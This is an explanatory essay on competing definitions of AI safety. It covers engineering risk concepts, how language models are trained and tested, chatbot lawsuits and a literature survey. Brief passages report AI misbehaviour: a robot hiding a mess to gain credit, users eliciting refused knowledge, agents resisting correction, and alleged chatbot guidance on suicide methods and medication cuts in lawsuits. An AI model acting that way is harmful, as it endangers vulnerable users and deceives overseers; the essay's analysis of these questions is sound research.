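# What AI safety means, and whether preventing present harm makes later AI safer

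## What "safe", "harm" and "risk" mean, and how AI models are trained and tested

AI safety is the field of research, engineering and policy that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. It took shape under that name in the 2010s and now includes university groups, teams inside the companies that build AI, and government institutes that test new models. People in the field disagree about what the name covers. Some mean limiting the harm a system could do to the people and societies that use it now, some mean preventing every kind of harm from AI, and others mean preventing catastrophe, up to human extinction, from systems far more capable than today's.

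The disagreement matters in practice because any widely used AI product builds up a record of the harm it has caused or avoided. If that record is evidence about how later, stronger systems will behave, then work on present harm (harm that AI systems in use today cause to users, third parties or society) is also work on long-term risk (the risk of very large or irreversible harm from more capable AI, whenever it comes). If the record is poor evidence, a company could do well at preventing present harm and learn little about long-term risk. Judging how good the evidence is requires some terms from older branches of engineering and a basic understanding of how developers make and test AI systems.

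### Safety as engineers define it

Safety science deals with accidents in aircraft, power stations, cars and other engineered systems. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives the field's dominant definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Industrial standards back this definition, including IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, and its automotive offshoot ISO 26262. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) adapts it for AI as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI".

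The harms in the traditional definition are harms to human health, property and the environment. Under health, engineers have mostly counted death, physical injury and severe psychological injury such as trauma. They also count lapses that bad design brings on, as when a crowded cockpit display slows a pilot's reactions. Discrimination and misinformation were at most side issues, though many people who work on AI now include them. Intent matters as well. Habli treats unintended harm as a safety accident or incident, and malicious harm as a security event. (A surgeon's incision is intended harm and is neither.)

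Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and in the simplest version engineers multiply the two. A fault that does $100 of damage once in 10,000 uses and a fault that does $10,000 of damage once in a million uses both cost one cent per use on average, but people might still accept the first and refuse the second. For AI, both likelihood and severity are often guesses. Habli calls risk a social construct because the estimates depend on things that are hard to quantify, like the quality of the training data or what users will do with a tool.

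Engineers can rarely remove all risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk the benefits justify. No measurement can settle this. Fearnley and Habli point out that the threshold for unacceptable risk varies with the industry and the application, and that it involves value judgements. Habli asks to whom a risk is unacceptable, and given what other considerations. A hospital with too few radiologists might accept an AI scan reader that a well-staffed hospital would reject, and the patient who would suffer from a missed tumour might disagree with both. They could all agree on the error rate and still disagree on whether the scan reader is safe, which is why Habli wants the people affected, or regulators they trust, to help make the decision.

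The same software can also be safe in one place and dangerous in another, depending on the equipment around it, the physical surroundings and the people who work with it. A vision system that reads stop signs well may fail when somebody puts stickers on one. The safety of a diagnostic tool depends on how well doctors can notice its mistakes. Engineers handle this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular application in a particular context. The British nuclear industry came up with the idea more than sixty years ago.

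General-purpose AI fits badly into this scheme. Habli complains that its developers often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose or context, while businesses that build products on a model often have no access to its inner workings or training data. Without a stated use, an engineer has little basis for estimating the likelihood of harm.

### What a system could do, tends to do and has done

Arguments about AI safety often fail to distinguish between a system's potential for harm, its propensity to cause harm, and the harm that has occurred. A chatbot that has learned enough chemistry to help somebody make a poison has the potential for harm. If its developers have trained it to refuse, and in tests it gives in to one such request in a thousand, that rate measures its propensity for the sort of request that the testers tried. The harm that has occurred is zero if nobody has yet hurt anyone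 with the chatbot's help.

In engineering, a risk can exist even if no harm occurs. Habli describes risk as the "idea of a possibility of danger", a phrase from a 1993 English court case against the trustees of the Science Museum in London. Inspectors had found the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease in the museum's cooling system. The trustees argued that the prosecution had not shown that any bacteria escaped to where the public could inhale them, but the court held that the possibility was enough.

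A failure proves that the potential for it was there, but a record without failures is only limited evidence of safety. As a rule of thumb, after n independent trials without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For example, 3,000 clean trials suggest a rate below one in a thousand. The rule assumes that future trials resemble the past ones, so it provides no bound for a new kind of user or a different model. Even if only one conversation in a million produced a dangerous answer, a product that handles a billion conversations a day would give about a thousand such answers daily.

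### How developers train a language model

The current debate centres mostly on language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, software splits an enormous collection of text and computer code into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network predicts each token from those before it. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the correct token would have had a higher probability. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, programming and much else, because all of it helps with the prediction.

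What comes out is a base model, and all it does is continue text. It will carry on from the first line of a bread recipe, and it will carry on from the first line of instructions for a bomb, as far as its knowledge goes. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers. But writing ideal answers is slow, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better. So the next stage uses ratings:

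1. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A person picks the better one, following written guidelines. These typically favour answers that are helpful and true, and rank a refusal above an answer that would help somebody commit a serious crime.
3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score.
4. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

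Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the usual version of step 3, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a two-point lead means about 88%. In step 4, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without it, training tends to produce strange answers that the reward model scores highly but no person would have picked.

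An AI can also do the rating. Developers write a set of principles, and a model judges which of two answers fits them better. Its judgements replace some or all of the human ones. This is cheaper and spares people from reading large amounts of vile material, but the model in training can pick up the rating model's blind spots. For mathematics and programming, developers also use rewards that don't depend on opinion, such as whether code passes its tests.

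Ratings mostly change propensity. A model that has learned to refuse questions about poisons generally still has the chemistry in its weights, and users keep finding wordings that get the model to reveal it. Ratings are also an indirect way to specify behaviour. Habli lists two features of modern AI that make safety engineering hard, the gap between what people intend and what they specify, and the opacity of the trained model. Both apply to ratings, because a rater chooses between two particular answers, and nobody can read from the weights what general rule, if any, the model has learned from thousands of such choices. Researchers use the word generalization for how behaviour learned in training carries over to situations that the training did not contain, and developers largely find out about it by testing.

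### Chatbots, agents and tests before release

A chatbot answers with text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many actions, using tools, with little supervision. Both can use the same underlying model, but an agent also has software that runs the model in a loop. The model writes a command, the software carries it out (runs a program, opens a web page, sends an email) and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. NIST, the US government's standards agency, describes agents as systems that "can automate complex tasks on behalf of users".

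Habli distinguishes AI that causes harm directly, like the software steering a driverless car, from AI that causes it through a person, like a tool that advises a doctor. A chatbot is usually the second kind, and an agent is often the first. Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each step of a 100-step task goes right 99% of the time, and nothing catches the errors, the whole task is completed without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

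Before release, developers typically run some tests of potential and some of propensity. To test potential, they check whether a model can, for instance, break into a computer network or give useful help with a biological weapon. They try to get the model's best performance, sometimes by using a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. To test propensity, they send it thousands of harmful and harmless requests and count the bad answers, and they hire people to trick it into misbehaving. They also give agents simulated jobs with planted opportunities to cheat or do damage. The developer then decides whether to release the model, and with what filters and monitoring. Some developers treat the release as a further source of evidence, an approach called iterative deployment.

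Governments also do some testing. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but it has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. The American centre also relies on voluntary agreements. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, contrasted this with cars, for which a federal agency runs crash tests, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and by November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research.

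### The phrase "AI safety"

The fear that machines will escape human control is much older than the phrase "AI safety". *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces it to early cybernetics and to Norbert Wiener, a founder of the field, who warned in 1960 of a catastrophe in which machines come to dominate people.

In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, David Krueger, an AI researcher and a founding research director of the British institute, writes that people worried about existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects) later adopted the term "AI safety", around 2015. Krueger sees this as an effort to make their concern respectable by broadening it to include problems like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and colleagues.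 The paper's running example is a cleaning robot, and its problems are practical, such as how to keep the robot from knocking over a vase as it crosses the room or from covering up a mess to get credit for a clean floor.

Once "AI safety" had a broader meaning, researchers with no particular interest in extinction began to describe their work that way, and those who did care about extinction looked for narrower terms. One was "alignment", which means getting an AI system to try to do what its designers or users intend, or what is right by human standards. Another was "AI existential safety", which Krueger says people popularized to fight the dilution. For a while people also spoke of "short-term" and "long-term" safety, but Krueger objects that these terms assumed existential risk was far off. "AI safety" is now again common shorthand for existential safety, though it still covers a larger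 set of concerns. Krueger recalls a researcher who recently claimed to "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier it might have been the other way round.

This is one participant's view, from inside the community that worries about extinction, and the part about motives is an interpretation. Fearnley and Habli cite other scholars who trace AI safety to systems engineering instead. Both histories influenced American policy proposals, and a model could satisfy one proposal while failing another. Wang contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which followed safety science and covered discrimination, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, vetoed by the governor, about mass casualties and huge financial losses.

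Governments have since moved away from the word "safety". Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The minister, Peter Kyle, also said that the institute's work would not change. His statement is a little hard to reconcile with the institute's position in 2024, when it listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the harms relevant to safety, as Fearnley and Habli note.

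The American institute dropped "safety" from its name but did not adopt "security". On 3 June 2025, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" and turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a year later a House committee voted unanimously for a bill to rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Then on 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". By early November the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its duties are nearly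 the same as in 2025 and still include testing models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

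## Safety as a limit on harm to present users and society

Some researchers want to apply the engineers' definition of safety to AI with few changes. They consider an AI system safe if its potential for harm stays within acceptable limits, and they think it is natural to check first for harm to its current users and their societies. Holders of this harm-constraint view come from different fields and don't use that name, so any single statement of it is a reconstruction.

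### The York researchers, Leveson and Khlaaf

The shortest version of this view is Habli's definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. In 2024, Habli wanted AI safety to cover everything from social bias to physical accidents. By January 2025, Habli and nine other York researchers had narrowed the scope. Their paper, *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), adds psychological harm to the physical harms that engineers have always counted, but leaves out systemic harms, such as racial bias in access to healthcare or the erosion of democratic norms. Systemic harms build up slowly and depend on politics and culture, and the researchers think existing methods of risk assessment can't handle them. They would classify these harms under "ethical AI", a much broader category that includes safety.

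They count any emotional or mental distress as psychological harm, even frustration. An annoying chatbot may still be safe, though, if the risk is acceptable. They draw a bow-tie diagram to show how an engineer might work on such harms. The unwanted event, in their example an abusive answer from a chatbot, goes in the middle, with causes such as poor monitoring on the left and the effects on users on the right. The engineer then adds controls on both sides. More adversarial testing makes the event rarer, and limits on how much a person can use the chatbot make it less damaging.

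The word "constraint" comes from Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT. In *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014) observe that a chemical plant exists to produce chemicals. Keeping toxins and shock waves away from bystanders is a constraint on how the plant may do this, not part of its mission. Accidents happen when the plant breaks such constraints.

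One of their examples is a reactor in England. Its designers had programmed the control computer to sound an alarm and leave every control as it was if it detected a fault anywhere in the plant. One day, the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, just after catalyst had gone into the reactor and as the cooling water was starting to increase. As designed, the computer held the water at a low rate, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. No component had failed, so checking each one would not have found the problem. This is why Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its managers and regulators.

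Leveson and Stephanopoulos wrote about chemical plants, but others have applied the idea to AI. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) adapts a list of Leveson's lessons into advice for AI developers, starting with the lesson that reliable components are not enough to make a system safe.

Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) objects to treating alignment as if it were safety. Khlaaf treats whether a system does what people intend as a question about its requirements. Safety also has to cover harm that comes from the intention itself. For example, a chatbot built to keep people talking might do so and harm some of them in the process.

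Khlaaf borrows the operational design domain from driverless cars. This is a description of the conditions a system is meant to work in. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets in a storm. For a general-purpose model, assessors would take each intended use separately and list the hazards, including hazards to people who never use the product. They would score each hazard by its probability and severity, add protections, and repeat the process until no undesirable risk remained.

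### The view as a condition

Put together, these ideas give a condition that a system has to meet. For every kind of harm *h*, every context of use *c* and every level of severity *s*:

$$P(\text{harm of kind } h \text{ with severity at least } s \mid \text{use in context } c) \le L_{h,c}(s)$$

The limit, *L*, gets stricter as severity increases. A health authority might accept a medical chatbot giving a needlessly alarming answer once in 1,000 conversations, but contributing to a serious injury only once in 10 million. The chatbot would be safe in that setting only if it met both limits.

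None of these researchers writes the condition this way. Khlaaf comes closest, giving each hazard a probability, a severity and a tolerable level of risk. But Khlaaf warns that people can't yet quantify AI failures as they do the failures of older systems, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Leveson would probably object to the *P*. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) reports Leveson's position that probability is unknowable, and one of the lessons on Dobbe's list is that probabilistic methods don't provide safety guarantees. A constraint in Leveson's sense is closer to a rule, such as "never add catalyst without enough cooling", together with the controls that enforce it. The formula is best read as stating how well the enforcement has to work, whether or not anybody can measure it.

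Treating safety as a constraint can lead to a different decision from treating it as a goal. Suppose a company can release one of two chatbots. The first does 100 units of good and 5 of harm, and the second does 140 units of good and 12 of harm. If the company subtracts harm from good, it gets 95 and 128 and releases the second. If there is a limit of 10 units of harm, it has to release the first, even if the second would do 1,000 units of good. The company can make a chatbot as useful as it likes as long as the harm stays within the limit.

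Usefulness still matters when somebody sets the limit. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that always putting safety first would mean never launching a spacecraft or generating electricity. Someone still has to trade safety against usefulness, but a limit changes who does so and when. Ideally, the decision no longer falls to a team with a launch date to meet. The paper describes this kind of deadline pressure at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, when the agency gave its shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a construction milestone for the space station while managers told them that safety came first.

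A limit on harm also has to specify whether it applies to the risk per user or to the total number of people harmed. By September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users. A serious harm that befalls one user in a million each week would harm 1,200 people a week, or about 62,000 a year. The company could grow indefinitely at that rate without breaking a per-user limit, but a limit on the number of people harmed would require the product to become safer as it grew. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025. A product that grew from that size to 1.2 billion would need to cut its rate of harm by about 40% to keep the number of victims constant.

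People who hold this view haven't settled on one way of counting harm, though some clearly care about totals. *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, by Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, reports on a January 2023 workshop of engineers, lawyers and AI researchers. The participants agreed that a system's scale contributes as much to its harmfulness as its direct impact on each person does.

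### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

There is data on one set of harms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users show signs of a mental-health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, and how much a new version of GPT-5 had improved the responses they get.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Fall in poor responses, real traffic | Fall in poor responses, rated by clinicians | Good responses in automated test, before and after |
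|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27%, 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77%, 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 80% | 42% | 50%, 97% |

OpenAI gave no head counts, but at 700 million weekly users, 0.15% is about a million people a week and 0.07% is about half a million, with some overlap between the groups. These figures don't show that ChatGPT harmed anybody, because many people are in distress at any time and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it.

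The shares are also hard to measure. If about 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everybody else would find 693 of the 700. It would also flag almost 10,000 people who don't show the signs. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

To measure improvement, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses with help from more than 170 clinicians, then compared models in three ways. It estimated how often responses in real traffic fell short of the guides, relative to the mid-August version of GPT-5. It asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate over 1,800 responses, using an older model, GPT-4o, as the baseline. It also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category. The clinicians agreed with one another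 on whether a response was acceptable between 71% and 77% of the time, so their ratings are a somewhat imprecise standard.

The jump from 27% to 92% probably overstates the improvement. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses. An old model is bound to do badly on a test built from its own failures, and a new model that fails just as often, but on different cases, would seem to have improved. The clinicians' figures are more modest, at 39% to 52%. Multiplying the failure rates on hard cases by the number of users in crisis also wouldn't give the number of bad conversations, because OpenAI picked the cases for their difficulty.

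Someone who holds the harm-constraint view would welcome these numbers but want more. OpenAI rated the model's responses but didn't track what happened to the people who read them. It also didn't say what rate of poor responses would be acceptable, and without that limit, a 65% reduction doesn't show that the product is safe.

### The Raine case and the argument from measurable harm

Even so, hardly any other part of AI safety has figures like these, and that is the best argument for the view. People can observe present harms, count them, and identify who is responsible. The lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine illustrates this.

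Adam Raine, a California teenager, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and later told it about his struggles with mental health. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the chatbot had given him information about suicide methods, offered to help him write a suicide note and drawn him away from people who could have supported him. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content, but the parents allege that the company still let the conversations continue.

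OpenAI offered its sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing. It also conceded that some safeguards might not work in long conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most*, it added that its filters had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated how serious it was. By October it had a test of long, difficult conversations and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on it. So within about two months of the lawsuit, the company had identified a specific weakness and measured how well its models handled it, which is hard to imagine for a harm that nobody has seen yet.

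The case also supports Khlaaf's point about intentions. The parents call their son's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", by which they mean a chatbot that seemed human and tended to flatter. They also allege that Altman brought forward the release of GPT-4o to compete with Google, leaving too little time for safety tests. If that is true, it resembles what Leveson and Stephanopoulos describe at Bhopal, the site of the 1984 chemical disaster in India. Financial pressure there had led managers to cut maintenance and turn off safety equipment, and an audit had noted many of the problems two years before the accident. (Nate Soares, who works on extinction risk, has drawn a different lesson from the Raine case, about future systems.)

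One death isn't enough to establish a rate. The flagged messages suggest that the company could have seen the danger in time, but the lawsuit, test and improvement all came after somebody had died. Any approach that waits for harm to appear has this serious weakness. People who hold this view know that, so they put a lot of effort into analysing hazards in advance.

### Chatbot laws and lawsuits

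Lawmakers have started to require this kind of safety. California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, designed to act as a friend or partner. The Los Angeles Times reported that the bill would require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including pointing them to crisis services, and to report how often suicidal thoughts came up. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which Fearnley and colleagues cite as a precedent, places a duty of care on online platforms and defines harm as "physical or psychological".

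SB 243 doesn't set a maximum rate of harm. It is a constraint in Leveson's sense, with the protocol as the control and the reports as a way of finding out whether the control works. (California deals with catastrophic risk in a separate law, SB 53.)

Lawsuits set limits after the fact, when a court decides whether a company exposed people to a danger it should have prevented. By late 2026 OpenAI faced many of them. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October alone. Eight came from the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts were due to consider many of the same claims in parallel.

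The states' main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. For example, they say the products encouraged suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and fed delusions. They also complain that OpenAI collected children's data and that its products gave poor tax advice and harmed critical thinking. To decide the main charge, a court may have to say what an ordinary customer understands by "safe", a question on which the researchers disagree.

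Private plaintiffs filed the other five complaints. One is a proposed class action over children's data, and the legal organization Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel brought the rest. They had already filed a dozen cases against OpenAI in California, many of which the courts have combined into one coordinated proceeding. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old. Not all the claims involve suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by the parents of a woman who died. They allege that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. These are all allegations, but they show that the harms have identifiable victims and a defendant that can be held responsible.

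### Starting with present users and stopping there

The harm-constraint view can cover future harm as well as present harm. Nothing in Habli's definition, Leveson's constraints or Khlaaf's risk assessments limits them to the present. Habli complains of an "unhealthy fixation on existential threats", but also criticizes people who deliberately play down pressing safety concerns.

Einarsson and colleagues say they want to go further. They propose that researchers identify the types of harm that AI causes, map them to types of system, quantify them, remedy them in existing products and finally prevent them in new ones. They think nobody will prevent harm from new systems before remedying the harm from existing ones. They mostly assert this claim rather than argue for it, but it is what extends the harm-constraint view from present users to the future. Someone could reject the claim and still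 accept the rest of the view.

People who limit safety to present users tend to do so through what they choose to measure. OpenAI announced only in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. A year earlier, Megan Garcia had sued the company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who she said had become obsessed with one of its chatbots. A developer that tests only for harms already on its list will be late to test for each new one. The York researchers instead leave systemic harms out of safety because they doubt that engineers can assess them. This argument is about methods and could change if the methods improve.

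### Bystanders, useless systems and harms without precedent

The view handles bystanders well. Leveson and Stephanopoulos mention them in their basic statement of what a plant must not do, and Khlaaf's list of people to consider includes those a model makes decisions about and those whose data trained it. Fearnley and colleagues describe a less obvious case involving Dora, an automated assistant that phones patients of Britain's National Health Service. If Dora takes the easy consultations, clinicians are left with only the difficult ones and may burn out faster. The state lawsuits also cover harm to outsiders, with claims that AI agents committed computer crimes. To support these claims, they cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

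Harm to society is harder to fit into this definition. The workshop's example was a social media user who scrolls through a feed and feels worse about their body. The harm to one person is small, but the participants thought it would be catastrophic across millions of users a day. A limit on total harm can cover this case, because the total is a sum of individual harms. It is much less clear how a limit would apply to a loss of trust in elections, because nobody suffers that loss as a separate event with a probability and a severity.

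People who hold this view disagree about how much harm to society counts as a safety problem. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Khlaaf, calls for tools that protect "users and society from unintended risks". The York group would treat much of the harm to society as a matter of ethics instead. That makes safety easier to assess, but a company could then truthfully call a product safe even if it made discrimination worse.

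A chatbot that refused every request would stay within almost any limit on harm, so the view seems to count it as safe. People who hold this view can agree that it is. A chemical plant that never opens is also safe, though it fails to produce chemicals. Safety is one of several properties that people want from a machine, and it would be odd if the word had to cover them all.

That reply is correct but incomplete, because refusing can itself do harm. A chatbot that ends a conversation with a person in crisis may leave them worse off than if it had continued the conversation and directed them to help. People disagree about this, and the Raines' lawyers want OpenAI to end such conversations automatically. Whether a system counts as safe also depends on the comparison. Einarsson and colleagues note that "safe" could mean that a system does no harm, that it does more good than harm, or that it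 does less harm than whatever it replaces. A useless chatbot that replaced a working helpline would not be safe in the last sense.

The view has the most difficulty with a harm that has never happened. There is no frequency to put into the formula, and if the harm is irreversible, even one failure is too many. A clean record doesn't help much, because by the 3/n rule of thumb it takes 3 billion trials without a failure to show that something happens less than once in a billion trials.

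Leveson's version of the view does better here than the formula, because engineers can set a constraint without knowing how often the harm occurs. As Dulac and colleagues point out, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses Leveson's method to analyze how people could lose control of AI. In that framework, control has been lost once a system operates outside its safety constraints. Before any disaster occurs, engineers can ask which constraints matter and what enforces them.

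The reply has limits, because somebody still has to think of the loss to write the constraint, even if they don't have to think of every cause. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) notes that engineers have traditionally used this kind of analysis on technologies where everybody agrees on what is unsafe, like an aircraft that could crash. There is no such agreement about AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* also leaves open whether the method will work for AI, because AI systems often learn from examples instead of following a written procedure. Engineers at a plant can enforce a constraint with a valve, but AI developers have fewer direct controls. They can restrict which tools a model may use, but for much of its behaviour they have to train the model to follow the constraint and then test whether the training worked.

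## Safety as the prevention of every kind of harm from AI

The York researchers left systemic harms such as discrimination out of safety because they doubted that engineers could assess them. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) would include those harms. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they define AI safety as a field of research to which a project belongs if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from the development and deployment of AI systems. They call this definition the Safety Conception.

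The Safety Conception answers a different question from the harm-constraint view. Habli and Leveson ask whether a system is safe, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which research counts as AI safety, and a person could accept both answers. Under the Safety Conception, only a project's aim matters, so research that fails to make anything safer still belongs to the field. Because the definition includes the word "development", it covers harms that occur before anyone uses the product, such as harm to the workers who process training data. The harm can be of any kind or size, so a project on biased hiring software counts just as much as one on AI-assisted terrorism.

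This definition makes the field very wide. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and frameworks. They complain that the terminology is so inconsistent that one word may refer to several problems.

### What the definition leaves out

Even so, the Safety Conception doesn't cover every moral question about AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude much research that has little to do with reducing harm, starting with work on power and legitimacy. People can ask whether a company has any right to decide what a billion users may read, even if its decisions hurt nobody. Proposals for accountability mostly aim at justice for people AI systems have already harmed, rather than at preventing further harm. Someone whose loan application an algorithm rejects may deserve an explanation even if giving one wouldn't improve the algorithm.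 Some researchers want AI to help people flourish, for instance through new forms of political representation.

In a footnote, the philosophers give a general reason for these exclusions. Safety researchers study how to prevent some outcome, so they assume that it is harmful and that people can measure whether it has happened. Research into whether those assumptions hold is often outside the field. For example, scholars disagree about whether an algorithm's fairness is measurable, and the answer affects whether work on fair algorithms could count as harm reduction.

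The boundary is sometimes hard to apply. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that research on private concentration of power clearly belongs to AI safety, yet they exclude questions about power and legitimacy. Presumably a project to stop a few companies from gaining too much power counts because it assumes that this would be harmful, while a project on who ought to hold power doesn't count. But it's difficult to say how much power is too much without a view about who ought to hold it. The problem is less serious than it looks because they allow a project to belong to several fields.

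### The concept people profess and the one they apply

Many AI safety researchers would probably agree with the Safety Conception if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many of them apply a narrower concept in practice. They borrow the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are using, and its operative concept, which determines how they sort actual cases.

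When Harding and Kirk-Giannini consulted Wikipedia's article on AI safety, it defined the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then added that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. *Artificial Intelligence* (D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), a review of approaches to safety, may be another example of a broad definition with a narrower emphasis. It describes the field as mitigating the harms that AI systems cause, but the approaches listed in its abstract include supervising systems more capable than their designers and making sure that powerful AI doesn't resist being shut down. The abstract gives less prominence to privacy and discrimination.

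Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this narrower concept the Catastrophic Conception. Under this conception, AI safety is mainly or only about catastrophic harm from future systems. They find it in the self-descriptions of organizations such as the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to keep powerful AI under control.

They describe a second rival, the Engineering Conception, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. It has to require engineering methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is, because if it required only the engineers' goal, it would be identical to the Safety Conception. The Engineering Conception includes tests of how a model performs on unusual inputs. It excludes philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power, and proposals to license AI models according to the computing power used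 to train them.

It isn't clear that many people hold this view in its strict form. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find it suggested in a 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, but they note that some other writers only want AI developers to learn from safety engineering. The harm-constraint view doesn't depend on this strict form, since an engineer can define a safe system in Habli's terms and still welcome a philosopher's help to work out what might go wrong.

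### What the published research is about

Counting papers is one way to find out which concept researchers apply. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched the academic databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers on AI or machine learning that also contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They narrowed the search with terms for the stages of a system's life, from design to removal. They found 2,666 papers up to 1 November 2023, and 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers. They screened titles and abstracts, then full texts, and kept 383 papers, excluding those that weren't mainly about AI, showed no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use.

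| Type of risk | Example | Papers | Share of the 383 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Mislabelled or corrupted data | 110 | 29% |
| Lack of monitoring | Models that nobody can interpret | 72 | 19% |
| System misspecification | Wrong requirements or poor design choices | 66 | 17% |
| Lack of control enforcement | Goals that conflict with human preferences | 57 | 15% |
| Unsafe exploration | Harmful actions during trial-and-error learning | 54 | 14% |
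| Adversarial attack | Inputs designed to fool a model | 49 | 13% |
| Non-stationary distribution | Conditions that change after training | 47 | 12% |
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that rewrite themselves or resist correction | 20 | 5% |

The counts add up to 475 because some papers address more than one risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh give percentages of that total, so their figure for noise and outliers, 23.2%, is lower than the one here.

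The last row includes papers that directly discuss existential risk, along with others, so by this sorting they make up at most 5%. Kasirzadeh (2025) calls them "only a very small fraction" in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, a short article about the review. The review concludes that AI safety continues older work on making technology safe, and that the field shouldn't be defined by extinction risk.

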